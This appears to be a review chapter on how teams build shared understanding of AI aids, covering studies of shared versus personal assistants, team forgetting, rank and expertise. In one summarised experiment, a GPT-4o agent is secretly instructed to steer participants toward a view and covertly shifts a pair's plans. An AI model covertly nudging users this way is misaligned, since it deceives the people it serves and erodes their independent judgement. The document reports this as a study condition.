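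When users corrected the agent, they couldn't see what had changed. One participant said the agent agreed when told to respond less often, but added, "I have no idea where that updated in her memory." This could be a serious problem for a team's shared model of the agent. If one member's correction changes how the agent behaves for everyone and nobody tells the others, they may decide the agent is erratic when it is following a colleague's instructions. The same participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people giving it orders.

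The agent also had trouble with out-of-date information. It treated every file in a shared folder as equally current and confidently cited old notes, "like it's the law of the land", as one user put it. It left comments pointing out contradictions between documents that were just successive drafts. Somebody who didn't know a file's history could easily have mistaken the agent's answer for the team's current view.

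The agent's presence could also reduce feedback. One participant described a "bystander effect", in which colleagues saw that the agent had reacted to a request for help and assumed that someone was dealing with it. If people assume the same about the agent's mistakes, nobody will report them.

Qadri and colleagues chose interviewees with a range of opinions and did not measure mental models, so the study can't show how common these problems were. Some of the paper's contributors built the agent, but not the ones who ran the interviews. The agent also did tasks of its own, so the findings apply only partly to an aid that just gives advice.

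### When people leave or the work changes

A team's model of an AI can go out of date even if the AI stays the same. If an AI errs on 40% of surgical patients and 13% of other patients, its overall error rate will rise from about 20% to 27% when the proportion of surgical patients on the ward rises from a quarter to a half. A team that had learned only the overall rate would now underestimate it. The rates for the two groups would still be correct, which is another reason to keep track of where errors occur.

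When a member leaves, the team loses whatever that person never wrote down or passed on. In the pooling example, losing one colleague's 20 cases would raise the standard error from 0.052 to 0.063. The loss is greater if each member knows about a different kind of error. If only the nurse understands the stray heart-rate readings and then leaves, the doctors may not realise what they have lost.

Research at the University of Texas at Austin suggests that AI can make a team forget. The McCombs School of Business article *AI: Not Always a Team Player* reports that AI boosted team learning at first, but that collective knowledge "dropped below collective forgetting after five weeks." Performance began to decline after six months.

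These results, including the decline after five weeks, come from a computer simulation, not from observations of a real team. *AI-human learning systems* (Figge, Anderson and Lewis, 2025) draws on earlier work with software engineering teams to simulate how individual knowledge, collective knowledge and the AI's knowledge affect each other over five years. Under typical settings, productivity rose to 12.5 times its starting level, then fell over the next three years to about three times that starting level.

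In *An Initial Dynamic Model of Transactive Memory Systems*, Anderson and Lewis (2005) modelled how groups learn by doing and how they lose knowledge when people leave or specialise too much, or when what they know becomes obsolete. In *A Dynamic Model of Individual and Collective Learning Amid Disruption* (2014), they examined how disruptive events affect learning and productivity.

A much simpler model than theirs shows why performance could start to fall long after the underlying problem begins. Suppose a team has 100 pieces of shared knowledge, and each week it forgets 2% of them and learns two new ones, so the total stays the same. Then an AI takes over some of the work through which members used to learn from each other, and they learn only one new piece a week. The total starts shrinking at once, but it is still about 80 after six months. In the long run it levels off at 50, where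 the team forgets one piece a week and learns one. Meanwhile, the AI may be making each person faster, which could hide the loss for a while.

Anderson, in *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse*, gives two reasons why AI might have this effect. People may specialise so quickly that they no longer understand each other's work or know who knows what, and the AI may take over tasks that used to build shared knowledge. Both are plausible, but a simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions, and the five-week figure depends on its settings. The simulation also measures collective knowledge about the team's work and does not separately measure whether members understand the AI.

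### Noticing that the model is out of date

Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research describe shared understanding as a cycle. People agree on enough to start work, their actions change the situation, their interpretations drift apart, and they have to rebuild a common basis for the next step. Some drift is harmless or even useful, but it becomes a problem when people's next actions depend on incompatible ideas.

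Their three cases suggest how drift can go unnoticed. Seven people in a machine-learning team said they had believed they shared an objective when their ideas of it differed slightly, and they often discovered this only at the next meeting. AI agents added to the problem by producing more work than any one person could follow. In a scientific team, three members gave different answers when an agent asked a question about the planned analysis. They resolved the difference by talking, but much of that kind of discussion never reached the shared files, so neither the agent nor an absent colleague could learn from it.

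The third case was the researchers' own workspace, where they kept goals, plans and transcripts of 186 meetings for people and agents to use. The team's thinking often changed without anyone updating the written goals, which the agents consulted first. Keeping more records did not solve the problem, because somebody still had to work out which ones were current.

Lindley and colleagues used the cases to develop their framework and have not tested it. The cases are also more about plans and goals than about when an AI errs. Still, one practical suggestion from the framework is to check a team's shared understanding at "consequential moments", when people are about to rely on something that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo.

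For the ward, such moments would include an update to the aid, the arrival of a new senior doctor or a change in the kind of patients it admits. The colleagues could take a few recent cases with known outcomes, each privately predict the aid's output, and then run the current version on those cases. If all three predict a false alarm after surgery and the aid doesn't give one, they should stop telling the next shift that it is "jumpy after surgery".

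## One AI for the team or one for each member

When the nurse and the two doctors test their understanding of the aid on old cases, they assume that they all use the same aid and see the same output. That assumption is safe if the hospital has installed one system on one screen, but less safe if each of them has an AI assistant on their own phone, because each can ask a different question and get an answer that nobody else sees.

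### What members see and what they have to report

Suppose the ward also gets a chatbot that answers questions about patients' records. The hospital could put it on a shared screen, let one person operate it, give everyone their own, or give it to only some of the staff.

| Arrangement | What members have in common | What they have to tell each other |
|---|---|---|
| One AI visible to all | The questions, the answers and any obvious mistakes | How they interpret the answers |
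| One AI operated by a single member | Whatever the operator passes on | What the operator asked, and which answers the operator threw away |
| A personal AI for each member | Perhaps the same product, but not the same answers | What each person asked, what the AI answered and whether anyone checked it |
| Unequal access | Whatever the members with an AI pass on | All of the above, and which parts of the work came from an AI |

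On a shared screen, the whole team can see the question as well as the answer. If the senior doctor types a leading question, the nurse can see that it led the AI to its answer. The nurse would miss this if the doctor asked on a phone and reported only the answer.

An operator can also unintentionally mislead colleagues about how reliable the AI is. Suppose the junior doctor gets 20 answers, four of them wrong, and discards three of the wrong ones before sharing the rest. The others hear 17 answers, one of them wrong, so the AI seems to err about 6% of the time when its true rate is 20%. A colleague who takes over the keyboard on the next shift will probably check its answers too little.

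With personal AIs, colleagues who get different answers may not know why. They may have worded the question differently or entered different facts. The answers may also vary by chance or reflect one colleague's earlier conversations with the AI. The colleagues may, in effect, be learning about different systems, in which case their mental models would differ even if both were accurate.

In a pair, unequal access means that only one member operates the AI. In a team of five, two members might each have an AI, and the other three might not know which parts of their colleagues' work came from an AI.

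### One ChatGPT or several

Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*, randomly assigned 435 working professionals and students to 122 teams of three to five. Some teams had no AI, some shared one ChatGPT access point, and some had one for each member. Every team wrote a series of articles about job-hunting for students and a digital strategy for a traditional retail chain. Six raters, who did not know which teams had used AI, scored each piece of work from 1 to 10.

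| | No AI | One AI | One AI per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 42 | 41 | 39 |
| Mean quality | 5.59 | 5.99 | 5.97 |
| Standard deviation of quality | 1.14 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

Having AI raised quality by about 0.4 points, but having more than one made no clear difference. After adjusting for the teams' characteristics, the estimated effect of the extra AIs was −0.02 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.29 to 0.25, calculated from the standard error. The extra AIs therefore probably added less than the first, but a modest benefit or harm is still possible. Li and colleagues also report odds of 1,355 to 1 in favour of no effect. Such odds depend heavily on how large an effect the researchers consider plausible beforehand, and the confidence interval is too wide to support that much certainty.

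Teams with several AIs produced more work that was very good, and more that was very bad, than teams with one. Li and colleagues suggest that some teams made use of the extra AIs while others struggled to coordinate. Larger teams seemed to gain more from the extra AIs, as did teams whose members already knew each other or scored higher on an IQ test. For overall quality, though, only the result for team size was significant at the 5% level.

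When every member had an AI, teams did better if one or a few members wrote most of the prompt text. How evenly members divided the number of exchanges with the AI did not predict quality. Li and colleagues conclude that a team may benefit from "AI specialists". But the teams decided for themselves who would use the AI most, so a team with a skilled prompt-writer may have done well because of that person's skill.

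The trial measured performance, prompts and how members perceived their team, but not members' mental models of ChatGPT. Ratings of coordination, information-sharing, confidence and satisfaction were similar whether teams had one AI or several. A team in which only the specialist knew when to distrust ChatGPT could have scored as well as one in which everybody knew. The tasks had no correct answers, so the trial could not show which arrangement led to more over-reliance.

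### Pairs of programmers

A shared display might still change how people treat an AI's suggestions. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) studied this with ten pairs of computer science students who already knew each other. Each student worked for 17 minutes in each of three conditions: with a partner and one shared AI, with a partner and a personal AI each, and alone with an AI. Partners worked remotely on the same code, and only one could edit it at a time. The AI gave hints on request and after five seconds without typing or talking.

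| | Pair with a shared AI | Pair with personal AIs | Alone with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsible for understanding suggestions before using them (out of 7) | 6.05 | 2.60 | 2.80 |
| Found the AI disruptive (out of 7) | 2.71 | 6.18 | 6.01 |
| Suggestions taken up | 67% | 45% | 83% |
| Share of code generated by the AI | 1.4% | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| Subtasks completed | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Students felt much more responsible for understanding a suggestion when their partner could see it too. One said they would try to understand the code before copying it if somebody was watching their prompts. Another liked the shared AI because otherwise a partner "could be referencing something that I don't see". A student with a personal AI had to describe its suggestion aloud and wished for a button to share it. But a personal AI also let one student check half-formed ideas privately before raising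 them.

The stronger sense of responsibility did not show up in the code. Pairs took almost none of their code from the AI in either arrangement, so having a partner seems to have mattered more than having a shared display. But one pair, who hardly spoke to each other, took 56% of their final code from the AI.

Daryanto and colleagues counted a suggestion as used if students discussed it or asked the AI a follow-up question, so a pair that talked about a bad hint and rejected it would have raised the figure for suggestions taken up. That figure is therefore better evidence that the partners paid attention to the shared AI than that they followed it.

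The two arrangements differed in more than who saw what. The shared AI could speak aloud, while the personal AIs could only write, and a pair with personal AIs got hints from two of them. The number of subtasks completed did not differ significantly among the three conditions, but with so few pairs the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Daryanto and colleagues measured perceptions, conversation and performance, but they did not ask partners separately what the AI was good at or when it would be wrong. Their study therefore cannot show whether a shared AI gave partners more similar or more accurate mental models. Students did give reasons for their proposals more often with a shared AI (5.3% of remarks) than with personal ones (2.6%), which is encouraging because giving reasons can reveal differences in understanding.

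### When only one partner has an AI

*Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity* (Han and Ren, 2025) reports the best results from pairs in which only one person could use the AI. In the study, 120 students at a university in China worked face to face in 60 pairs. Each pair wrote a press release for an electric bicycle without AI, then one for augmented-reality glasses. For the second task, one randomly chosen partner could use the language model Kimi in 40 pairs, and both partners could use it in the other 20. Marketing professionals rated the press releases from 1 to 7.

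| | One partner had AI | Both had AI | Neither had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 20 | 60 (first task) |
| Quality | 5.65 | 5.25 | 4.98 |
| Minutes taken | 10.0 | 15.2 | 30.5 |
| Distance between partners' speech | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

The comparison between the first two columns is stronger because pairs were randomly assigned to have one user or two. Every pair first did the task without AI for a different product, so practice or the change of product could explain part of the difference between the third column and the other two.

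Han and Ren think unequal access helped by keeping the partners' perspectives apart. To measure this, they used a language model to turn everything each partner said into a list of numbers, *W*, and calculated the distance between the two lists:

*d* = 1 − cos(*W*₁, *W*₂)

The distance is zero when the two lists point in the same direction, and it grows as what the partners say becomes less alike. It was lower when both partners had AI than in either of the other conditions, which fits the idea that two people who consult the same AI start to talk alike. Pairs with one AI user also disagreed more often. More disagreement was correlated with greater distance, and greater distance was correlated with higher quality.

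Han and Ren call the distance cognitive diversity, but it doesn't measure mental models of the AI. If one partner reads out Kimi's draft and the other comments on it, their words will differ even if they think the same about Kimi. Two people could also use similar words while one trusts the AI and the other doesn't.

In pairs in which only one partner used AI, the number of questions each partner asked was also less equal, which may have saved time. Han and Ren suggest that the partner without AI asked and the partner with it answered. However, their measure divides the larger number of questions by the smaller, so it doesn't show which partner asked more. The partner with AI might have asked most of them, with questions such as "Does this sound right?"

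Concentrated use of the AI was associated with better writing in both this experiment and Li's trial, but neither shows that it gives a team a better understanding of the AI. Somebody who only hears the finished sentences learns little about the drafts the user rejected. A pair might even finish in ten minutes because the person without AI leaves most decisions to the person with it. That may do no harm for a press release, but on the ward only one colleague would be able to notice when the chatbot was wrong.

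### A sprint with private sessions

The problem grows when every member produces material with an AI and the others have to judge it. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026), twelve applied AI researchers in three teams of four had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper. They could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot as they liked. A silent observer sat with each team and recorded what the team did with the AI outputs.

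The observers logged 33 interactions with AI. The teams accepted one output and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. People may have judged those outputs privately, or the observers may have been too busy to keep up. Twelve people with free use of AI for 100 minutes probably made far more than 33 requests, so observers and teammates may have missed much of what they did.

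The teams' own accounts are consistent with this. In one team, a member used Claude to summarize the team's hypotheses, but the summary was full of unexplained acronyms and the other members found it hard to understand. The person who ran the session could have explained the acronyms, but the explanations were not in the document. In another team, one member combined everyone's results "subjectively". A member of the third team wrote that AI was a multiplier "for personal work, not team work."

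Sankaran and Banerjee call the private sessions "research silos". A teammate judging a claim from a colleague's session needs to know what the colleague asked, what information the AI had and what the colleague had already checked. Without knowing these things, the teammate can only trust the colleague, redo the work or accept the claim unchecked. Two of the three teams said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". One team stopped using AI to design its experiment, where an error would have been hard to undo. When asked what they would change, every team wanted to do the stages one after another instead of in parallel.

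The sprint had no comparison group without AI or with a shared AI, so the deadline alone could have caused these problems. Four people who each write a section without AI in 100 minutes may not read each other's work either. Sankaran and Banerjee present the sprint as a source of hypotheses, and they did not measure what anyone believed about the AI tools.

### An AI at the table, at the edge or in another room

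Even an AI that everyone can consult gives a team common evidence only if they pay attention to it together, and this depends partly on where it appears on the screen. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, had 18 pairs discuss three topics by video call with a voice agent called Lisa, built on GPT-4o. The topics, such as how to use limited space in a school on Mars, had no correct answers. Lisa had instructions to nudge people towards a particular view, which the participants did not know. Each pair used three layouts:

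- At the table, Lisa appeared as large as the people, could speak in a pause and raised a hand with an audible ping.
- At the edge, Lisa was smaller and could only raise a hand, silently, until somebody invited the agent to the table.
- In breakout rooms, Lisa was absent from the main call, and each person could leave to talk to the agent privately.

When the agent, Lisa, was at the table, people put off answering its raised hand but rarely ignored it for good. They often turned to it during a lull or asked it for a "sanity check" when they already agreed, which gave it more chances to push its view. Placing Lisa at the edge was meant to give people more control, but most noticed the raised hand and, out of curiosity, invited it in earlier than they had planned. Most then left it at the table for the rest of the discussion. Sending it away could require negotiation, and one participant challenged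 a partner by asking, "Why'd you kick her out?"

When both partners could hear the agent, Lisa, they challenged it together. Usually the person with the stronger opinion objected first, and then the other began to question it too. They also corrected for its bias towards one of them. One participant, worried that a partner might feel outnumbered by "me and this AI thing", made a point of agreeing with the partner's ideas. But people also said they had been more polite to the agent than they would have been in private, because someone whose opinion mattered to them was watching.

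In the breakout layout, people who disagreed with Lisa, the AI agent, left the room, so their partners never heard the argument. When they returned, every pair discussed what Lisa had said, but people regularly reported only the parts that supported their own position. Some had gone in to get arguments to use against their partner. In one pair, one person asked how to persuade the other, who asked for an argument that would "destroy their reasoning". Participants with strong opinions reported looking out for errors less in breakout rooms than when Lisa started at the edge (*p* < .001). Those with flexible opinions showed no such difference.

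The private conversations could also steer both partners the same way without their noticing. One pair had agreed to build a school course around cultural experiences. They then talked separately to Lisa, whose instructions were to promote the idea of an interconnected world, and both came back talking about trade. Each could easily have taken the other's interest in trade as an independent reason to include it.

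Johnson and colleagues changed more than the agent's position on the screen, so position may not explain all the differences. For example, the agent in the breakout rooms could not hear the main discussion. Ratings of how useful and influential the agent was did not differ significantly among the layouts. The study recorded conversations and perceptions but did not test what partners understood about the agent. The results suggest that, on the ward, moving an alert from the centre of a display to a corner could change how often staff discuss the aid together, even if the alert's information stays the same.

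### Separate agents for separate users

Personal AIs can also act for their users, booking appointments or spending a budget, and then the AIs have to coordinate. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Worse Together*, using only simulated users. They ran up to five AI models through 77 scenarios in four environments. In each scenario, several users wanted different things from one shared resource. Either a single agent, the coordinator, served all of them, or each user had a separate agent that could message the others.

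The teams of agents usually did worse. These are the results for one of the models, Claude Opus 5, in three of the environments.

| Environment | What the score measures | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue for merging code | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
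| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged meals and trips for groups in which one user had made a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

When the assistants worked as a team, poor communication was one problem, and another was that the agent placing the final order often did so before reading its messages. That agent had been sent the special request in 94–99% of cases, but had it in view when ordering in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. Claude Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they reran the same cases without the rule.

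At the clinic, by contrast, four of the five models did at least as well when their agents could not message each other. All the agents could read and write the same patient notes, which seem to have given them much of what they would otherwise have learned from messages. Better instructions helped even more. With rules such as booking an urgent patient before ending the call, the Claude Opus 5 team succeeded in 95% of cases and overtook its coordinator, so separate agents do not necessarily do worse.

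These results are about how well AI agents coordinate, not about people's mental models of the agents or of each other. The simulated users also had competing goals, unlike three colleagues who all want the right treatment for a patient. The results still offer a practical warning that sending a colleague an AI's answer does not ensure that the colleague reads it before acting.

### Common evidence and common errors

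A single AI gives team members the same answers to discuss, but it also exposes them all to the same mistakes. When members copy one adviser, their majority vote can become less accurate even if each member's accuracy stays the same. Personal AIs avoid this problem only if they make different mistakes and their users compare answers.

Suppose two colleagues ask the same yes-or-no question of an AI that is right 80% of the time. If they share one AI, it is wrong in 20% of cases, and they have no second answer to compare. If they have two AIs that err independently, both are wrong in only 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2), and the answers conflict in 32% (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A conflict gives them a reason to check, though it does not show which answer is right.

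Colleagues can easily miss that warning. If two colleagues each mention their AI's answer only half the time, whatever it was, they will hear both answers in a quarter of cases and notice a conflict in just 8% of cases. If they mostly report answers that support their own view, as many of Johnson's participants did, they may also mistake a conflict between two AIs for an ordinary difference of opinion between two people.

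Two copies of the same model are unlikely to err independently. If they always gave the same answer, both would be wrong in 20% of cases, as with a shared AI. But the team would be worse off in one respect, because a matching answer on a second phone would seem like confirmation, whereas everyone looking at a shared screen can see that there is only one source.

The colleagues could combine the arrangements. They could each write down a judgement before looking at one AI together, which would preserve some independent opinions while giving them common evidence about the AI. Or they could question it separately and keep all the sessions in one log that everyone can open. Programmers in Daryanto's study and researchers in the sprint asked for a way to share their sessions. In the experiment by Córdova and co-workers, private and group-wide messages from an AI facilitator raised the number of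 correct decisions equally, so private use need not harm a decision. However, those facilitators gave no advice that members could compare.

A shared log would let the nurse see that the senior doctor had asked a leading question, and let the junior doctor's colleagues see the three wrong answers that never reached them. It would also let the team learn from more cases than they could watch together on one screen. But somebody would have to read the log, and the researchers in the sprint struggled to keep up with what their AI tools produced in 100 minutes.

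## How expertise, rank and roles shape the team's model

Expertise, rank and roles can each shape a team's model of an AI. People with different expertise notice different errors. In the log of a ward's AI sessions, for example, a nurse might look for stray readings and a senior doctor for surgical cases. Colleagues also give more weight to what senior members think. Finally, one person may interpret the AI for everyone else. If a junior doctor reads the log for the whole team, the others will learn only what the junior doctor thinks is worth passing on.

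Rank can distort a team's estimate of an AI aid's false alarm rate even if nobody miscounts. Suppose the nurse has checked 30 of the aid's alerts about surgical patients and found that 12 were false alarms (40%). The junior doctor has found 7 in 20 (35%) and the senior doctor 1 in 10 (10%). Pooling their cases gives 20 in 60, or 33%. But if the team gives the senior doctor's figure 60% of the weight and splits the rest equally between the other two, its estimate is 21%.

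### Confident dissenters

In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025) studied when people who know different things gain from talking. In one experiment, 30 medical students in ten trios answered 42 two-option medical questions alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then discussed the questions by text chat and answered again, without having to agree. Average accuracy rose from 75.4% to 85.2%. Accuracy hardly changed among 30 other students who answered twice without discussion.

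When one student disagreed with the other two, the pair was usually right. But dissenters who had given the highest confidence rating were right in 20 of 28 cases (71.4%).

Sheffer and colleagues use such patterns to calculate how much a group could gain from talking. They ask what would happen if one side adopted the other's answer at exactly the confidence levels where the other side is right more often:

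Potential gain = Σ (*n_c* / *N*) × max(0, *p_c* − *r_c*)

Here *n_c* is the number of questions at confidence level *c*, and *N* is the total number of questions. The side that might switch is right with frequency *r_c*, and the other side with frequency *p_c*. For the trios, the gain is 28/420 × (71.4 − 28.6) = 2.9 percentage points.

The potential gain was larger when 30 students each discussed questions about child patients with the language model GPT-4 Turbo. On 106 of the 561 questions analysed, the partner with the better overall score had low confidence. That partner was right on only 24.5% of them, compared with 67.0% for the weaker partner, so the potential gain was 106/561 × 42.5 = 8.0 percentage points. The AI was the better partner in 26 of the 30 pairs, but input from students still improved some of its answers. In one exchange, the AI corrected its answer after a student supplied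 a prescribing rule for children. In another, a student gave up a right answer because the AI expressed full confidence in a wrong one.

Across 56 groups, including some made up only of AI models, the potential gain explained about 9% of the variation in how much discussion helped, so it is a poor guide to any one team. The students also chose which questions to discuss with the AI. They differed in what they knew about medicine, not in profession or in their understanding of the AI, so applying the result to nurses and doctors judging an aid is an inference.

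Disagreement helps less when nothing indicates who knows better. Tsuchiya and Baba found that disagreement within a panel of AI advisers could make people rely less on the majority without making their decisions more accurate. Likewise, the most cognitively diverse groups in Chiang's first experiment followed the AI less often but were not reliably more accurate.

### When a junior member disagrees

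A junior member may stay silent even when certain and right. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested two ways an AI could help. They divided 96 Korean participants into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a risky one. Juniors believed that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, though everyone received the same amount.

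The groups used text chat to decide whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. They made one decision without AI and the other with an AI built on GPT-4o. In half the groups, the AI regularly posted counterarguments to the majority view. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this.

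| Juniors' experience | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (out of 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (out of 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process (out of 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI generated its own counterarguments. They felt less safe when it relayed their messages, although they may have written more (that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons). Interviews suggest they felt less safe because they expected their ideas to carry more weight coming from the AI, then watched the seniors brush them aside. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Juniors had less reason to take it personally when seniors ignored a counterargument that the AI had generated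 itself.

In the experiment, about 80% of decisions matched the seniors' preference. The tasks had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether more dissent would have improved the decisions. Only 12 juniors took part with each version of the AI. On the ward, the result suggests that the nurse should mention the walk to the bathroom herself. If a chatbot raised it for her, the doctors might discount it, and she could not easily answer their questions.

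### A manager with two AI agents

People in charge often work from summaries, so they need to know how the summaries can go wrong. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) put 80 online participants in this position. Each participant managed two AI agents in a simulated storm relief operation. One agent suggested where to put food, and the other suggested where to put a generator. Participants could see maps of population and power cuts, but they had to rely on a combined map from the agents for flooding and no-go areas.

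The experiment had four groups of 20 participants. In two groups, both agents handled the flooding and no-go data in the same way, so their maps were identical, and both were wrong in half the tasks. In the other two, the agents worked inconsistently and their maps could conflict, with one wrong in half the tasks. One group in each pair received a briefing on how the agents processed information and made errors. All the agents gave good suggestions half the time. Over 12 tasks, Narayanan and Feigh recorded the quality of the placements, the time taken, how often participants opened the maps, and how often they agreed with the agents. Participants also rated their workload and the agents.

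When the agents' maps were identical, the briefing made no significant difference to decision quality (*p* = .84). When they conflicted, people without the briefing made better decisions on average (*p* < .01). They also took longer and opened the maps more often. Narayanan and Feigh think the conflict made them vigilant, while the briefing at first gave the others an "illusion of understanding".

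Narayanan and Feigh's experiment does not show that people who had the briefing improved faster than those who did not. Briefed people improved by 1.03 points per task and the others by 0.57, a difference of 0.46 points with a standard error of about 0.57. Narayanan and Feigh see a long-term benefit in the briefing because only the briefed people's improvement was statistically significant.

Briefed participants also agreed with the agents more often, but their reliance was no more appropriate. Half the suggestions were right, so the extra agreement meant accepting more good suggestions and more bad ones, in roughly equal numbers. The clearest benefits were that they worked faster and, when the maps conflicted, found the task less demanding.

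Each team had only one person, so the experiment cannot show how a manager's model of an AI affects their staff. It does suggest a risk in telling a new senior doctor that the aid is "jumpy after surgery". The doctor may feel that this settles the matter and check less than someone who wasn't told this but can see that two sources conflict.

### The officers who explained the predictions

In other organisations, managers learn about an AI from the colleagues who report its output. Waardenburg (2021), in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, describes how this worked in the Dutch police, after observing intelligence officers for 565 hours between 2016 and 2019. A system called CAS predicted where and when crimes such as burglary would occur and mapped the locations. The officers, who had done low-status back-office work searching police databases, now had to make the predictions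 useful to police managers. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, the journal article based on this research, describes how they went from messengers to interpreters to "curators", who replaced the system's judgements with their own.

At first the officers passed every prediction on to police managers. To compile a weekly overview, they selected a timeframe from a menu 168 times and copied each prediction into a document. One officer assumed that "all police managers probably know what's behind the predictions", but the managers did not know, and they had little use for the long lists.

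The officers then tried to explain the predictions. They asked data scientists whether last week's crimes counted more than last year's, and asked police officers about the locks and street lighting in the areas CAS had marked. But they could not find out which variables had turned a particular square red. The data scientists had assumed the officers would not need to know this.

In the end the officers worked out explanations and recommendations themselves. One described guessing why a square had turned red and then finding a recommendation to fit the guess. Another no longer trusted the system's predictions of public nuisance and preferred what the officers could find in police databases. By this time, according to one officer, managers "actually always follow our recommendations".

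The data scientists had wanted the officers to add local knowledge. One suggested that officers might explain a burglary prediction by pointing to drug users in the area and houses with bad locks. Those details could be true of the neighbourhood but unrelated to why CAS made the prediction. A manager who heard them might learn something about burglary but misunderstand how CAS works. And if officers replaced a prediction with their own view, managers could credit or blame CAS for the officers' judgement.

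The officers' judgements may well have been better than the system's, since they talked to people who knew the streets, but observing one group cannot show this. Managers who heard only the final recommendation could not tell how much of it came from the AI. A junior doctor who becomes the person on the ward who "understands the AI" could end up in the same position as the officers, especially if nobody else looks at the AI's output.

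### Speaking up in intensive care

In an intensive care unit, several people at the bedside can consult the same machine. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) observed 45 four-person teams of doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital. Each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin simulating a critically ill patient. The AI was a ventilator that adapts to the patient's breathing and displays data about it, and everyone had worked with it for at least six months.

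The researchers wanted to know how teams use an AI as part of their transactive memory, their knowledge of who knows what. A trained observer coded the teams' behaviour from video. The researchers then tested whether one kind of behaviour directly followed another more or less often than expected by chance. A *z*-value above 1.96 means significantly more often, and one below −1.96 significantly less often.

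| What happened | What followed | Higher-performing teams (*z*) | Lower-performing teams (*z*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone consulted the AI | A new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Someone consulted the AI | Someone voiced a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Someone asked a colleague | A new hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Someone asked a colleague | Someone voiced a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |

The higher-performing teams differed from the others in what they did after consulting the AI, not in how often they consulted it. The evidence is stronger for voicing doubts (5.09 versus 0.87) than for hypotheses (3.01 versus 1.55). In a rough test, the gap in doubts is significant, while the gap in hypotheses is not close to significant.

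Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people feel safer raising a doubt when they can point to information from a machine. The negative values for asking a colleague may arise simply because colleagues usually answer questions, so the next remark is less likely to be a new idea or an objection.

The study was observational, so good teams may just have made better use of everything around them. It also didn't test whether team members understood when the ventilator's data could mislead them. Bienefeld and colleagues warn that people who "hide behind the technology" may stop raising their own equally valid doubts.

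Lee's later experiment suggests that it matters who voices a doubt. In Lee's groups, the AI voiced the junior's doubts and seniors dismissed them, whereas people in intensive care used a machine's data to support doubts they voiced themselves. The settings were too different for a firm comparison, but both results suggest that it is better for a nurse to point to the time of the heart-rate reading and explain what it means. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (2026) proposes that AI systems could map who knows what, so that colleagues can find the right person to ask. With such a map, a new doctor on the ward might learn to ask the nurse about stray readings.

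### Commercial and technical staff at Procter & Gamble

An AI can also make people in different professions produce more similar work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a 2024 field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The researchers randomly assigned 791 staff (776 provided complete data) to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one from research and development. Participants spent a day developing ideas for their own business units, and expert evaluators rated how technical each proposal was.

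Without AI, commercial staff working alone tended to propose commercial ideas, and technical staff technical ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared. AI also helped people who rarely worked on new products do about as well alone as pairs that included somebody with regular experience.

Proposals from pairs without AI tended to be either technical or commercial, perhaps because one partner dominated, while proposals from pairs with AI were more evenly mixed. The evidence is modest. The study's measure of how far the proposals fell into two clusters was 0.564 without AI, only slightly above the score of about 0.556 for a flat distribution, and 0.482 with AI.

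People who submitted similar proposals may still have had different models of the AI. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text, so a chemist and a marketer could submit equally balanced proposals that the same system had mostly written. The chemist might have known that the AI's technical claims were shaky and corrected two of them, while the marketer trusted them all. The published article lists people's mental models of AI, and whether these match what the technology can do, as an open question.

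Some results suggest that AI weakened people's judgement of their ideas. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. The AI users still ended up with better ideas on average, because the five they chose from were better.

### The same knowledge or divided knowledge

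A hospital could train everyone on the ward to recognise all the aid's known weaknesses, or let each person specialise. Shared knowledge is more useful when anyone may have to act alone or immediately. A nurse alone at the bedside at night can't use what only the senior doctor knows about the aid's weaknesses with surgical patients. Shared knowledge also makes a team less dependent on a go-between. Police managers who had known how little CAS revealed about its reasons could have asked the officers where their explanations came from.

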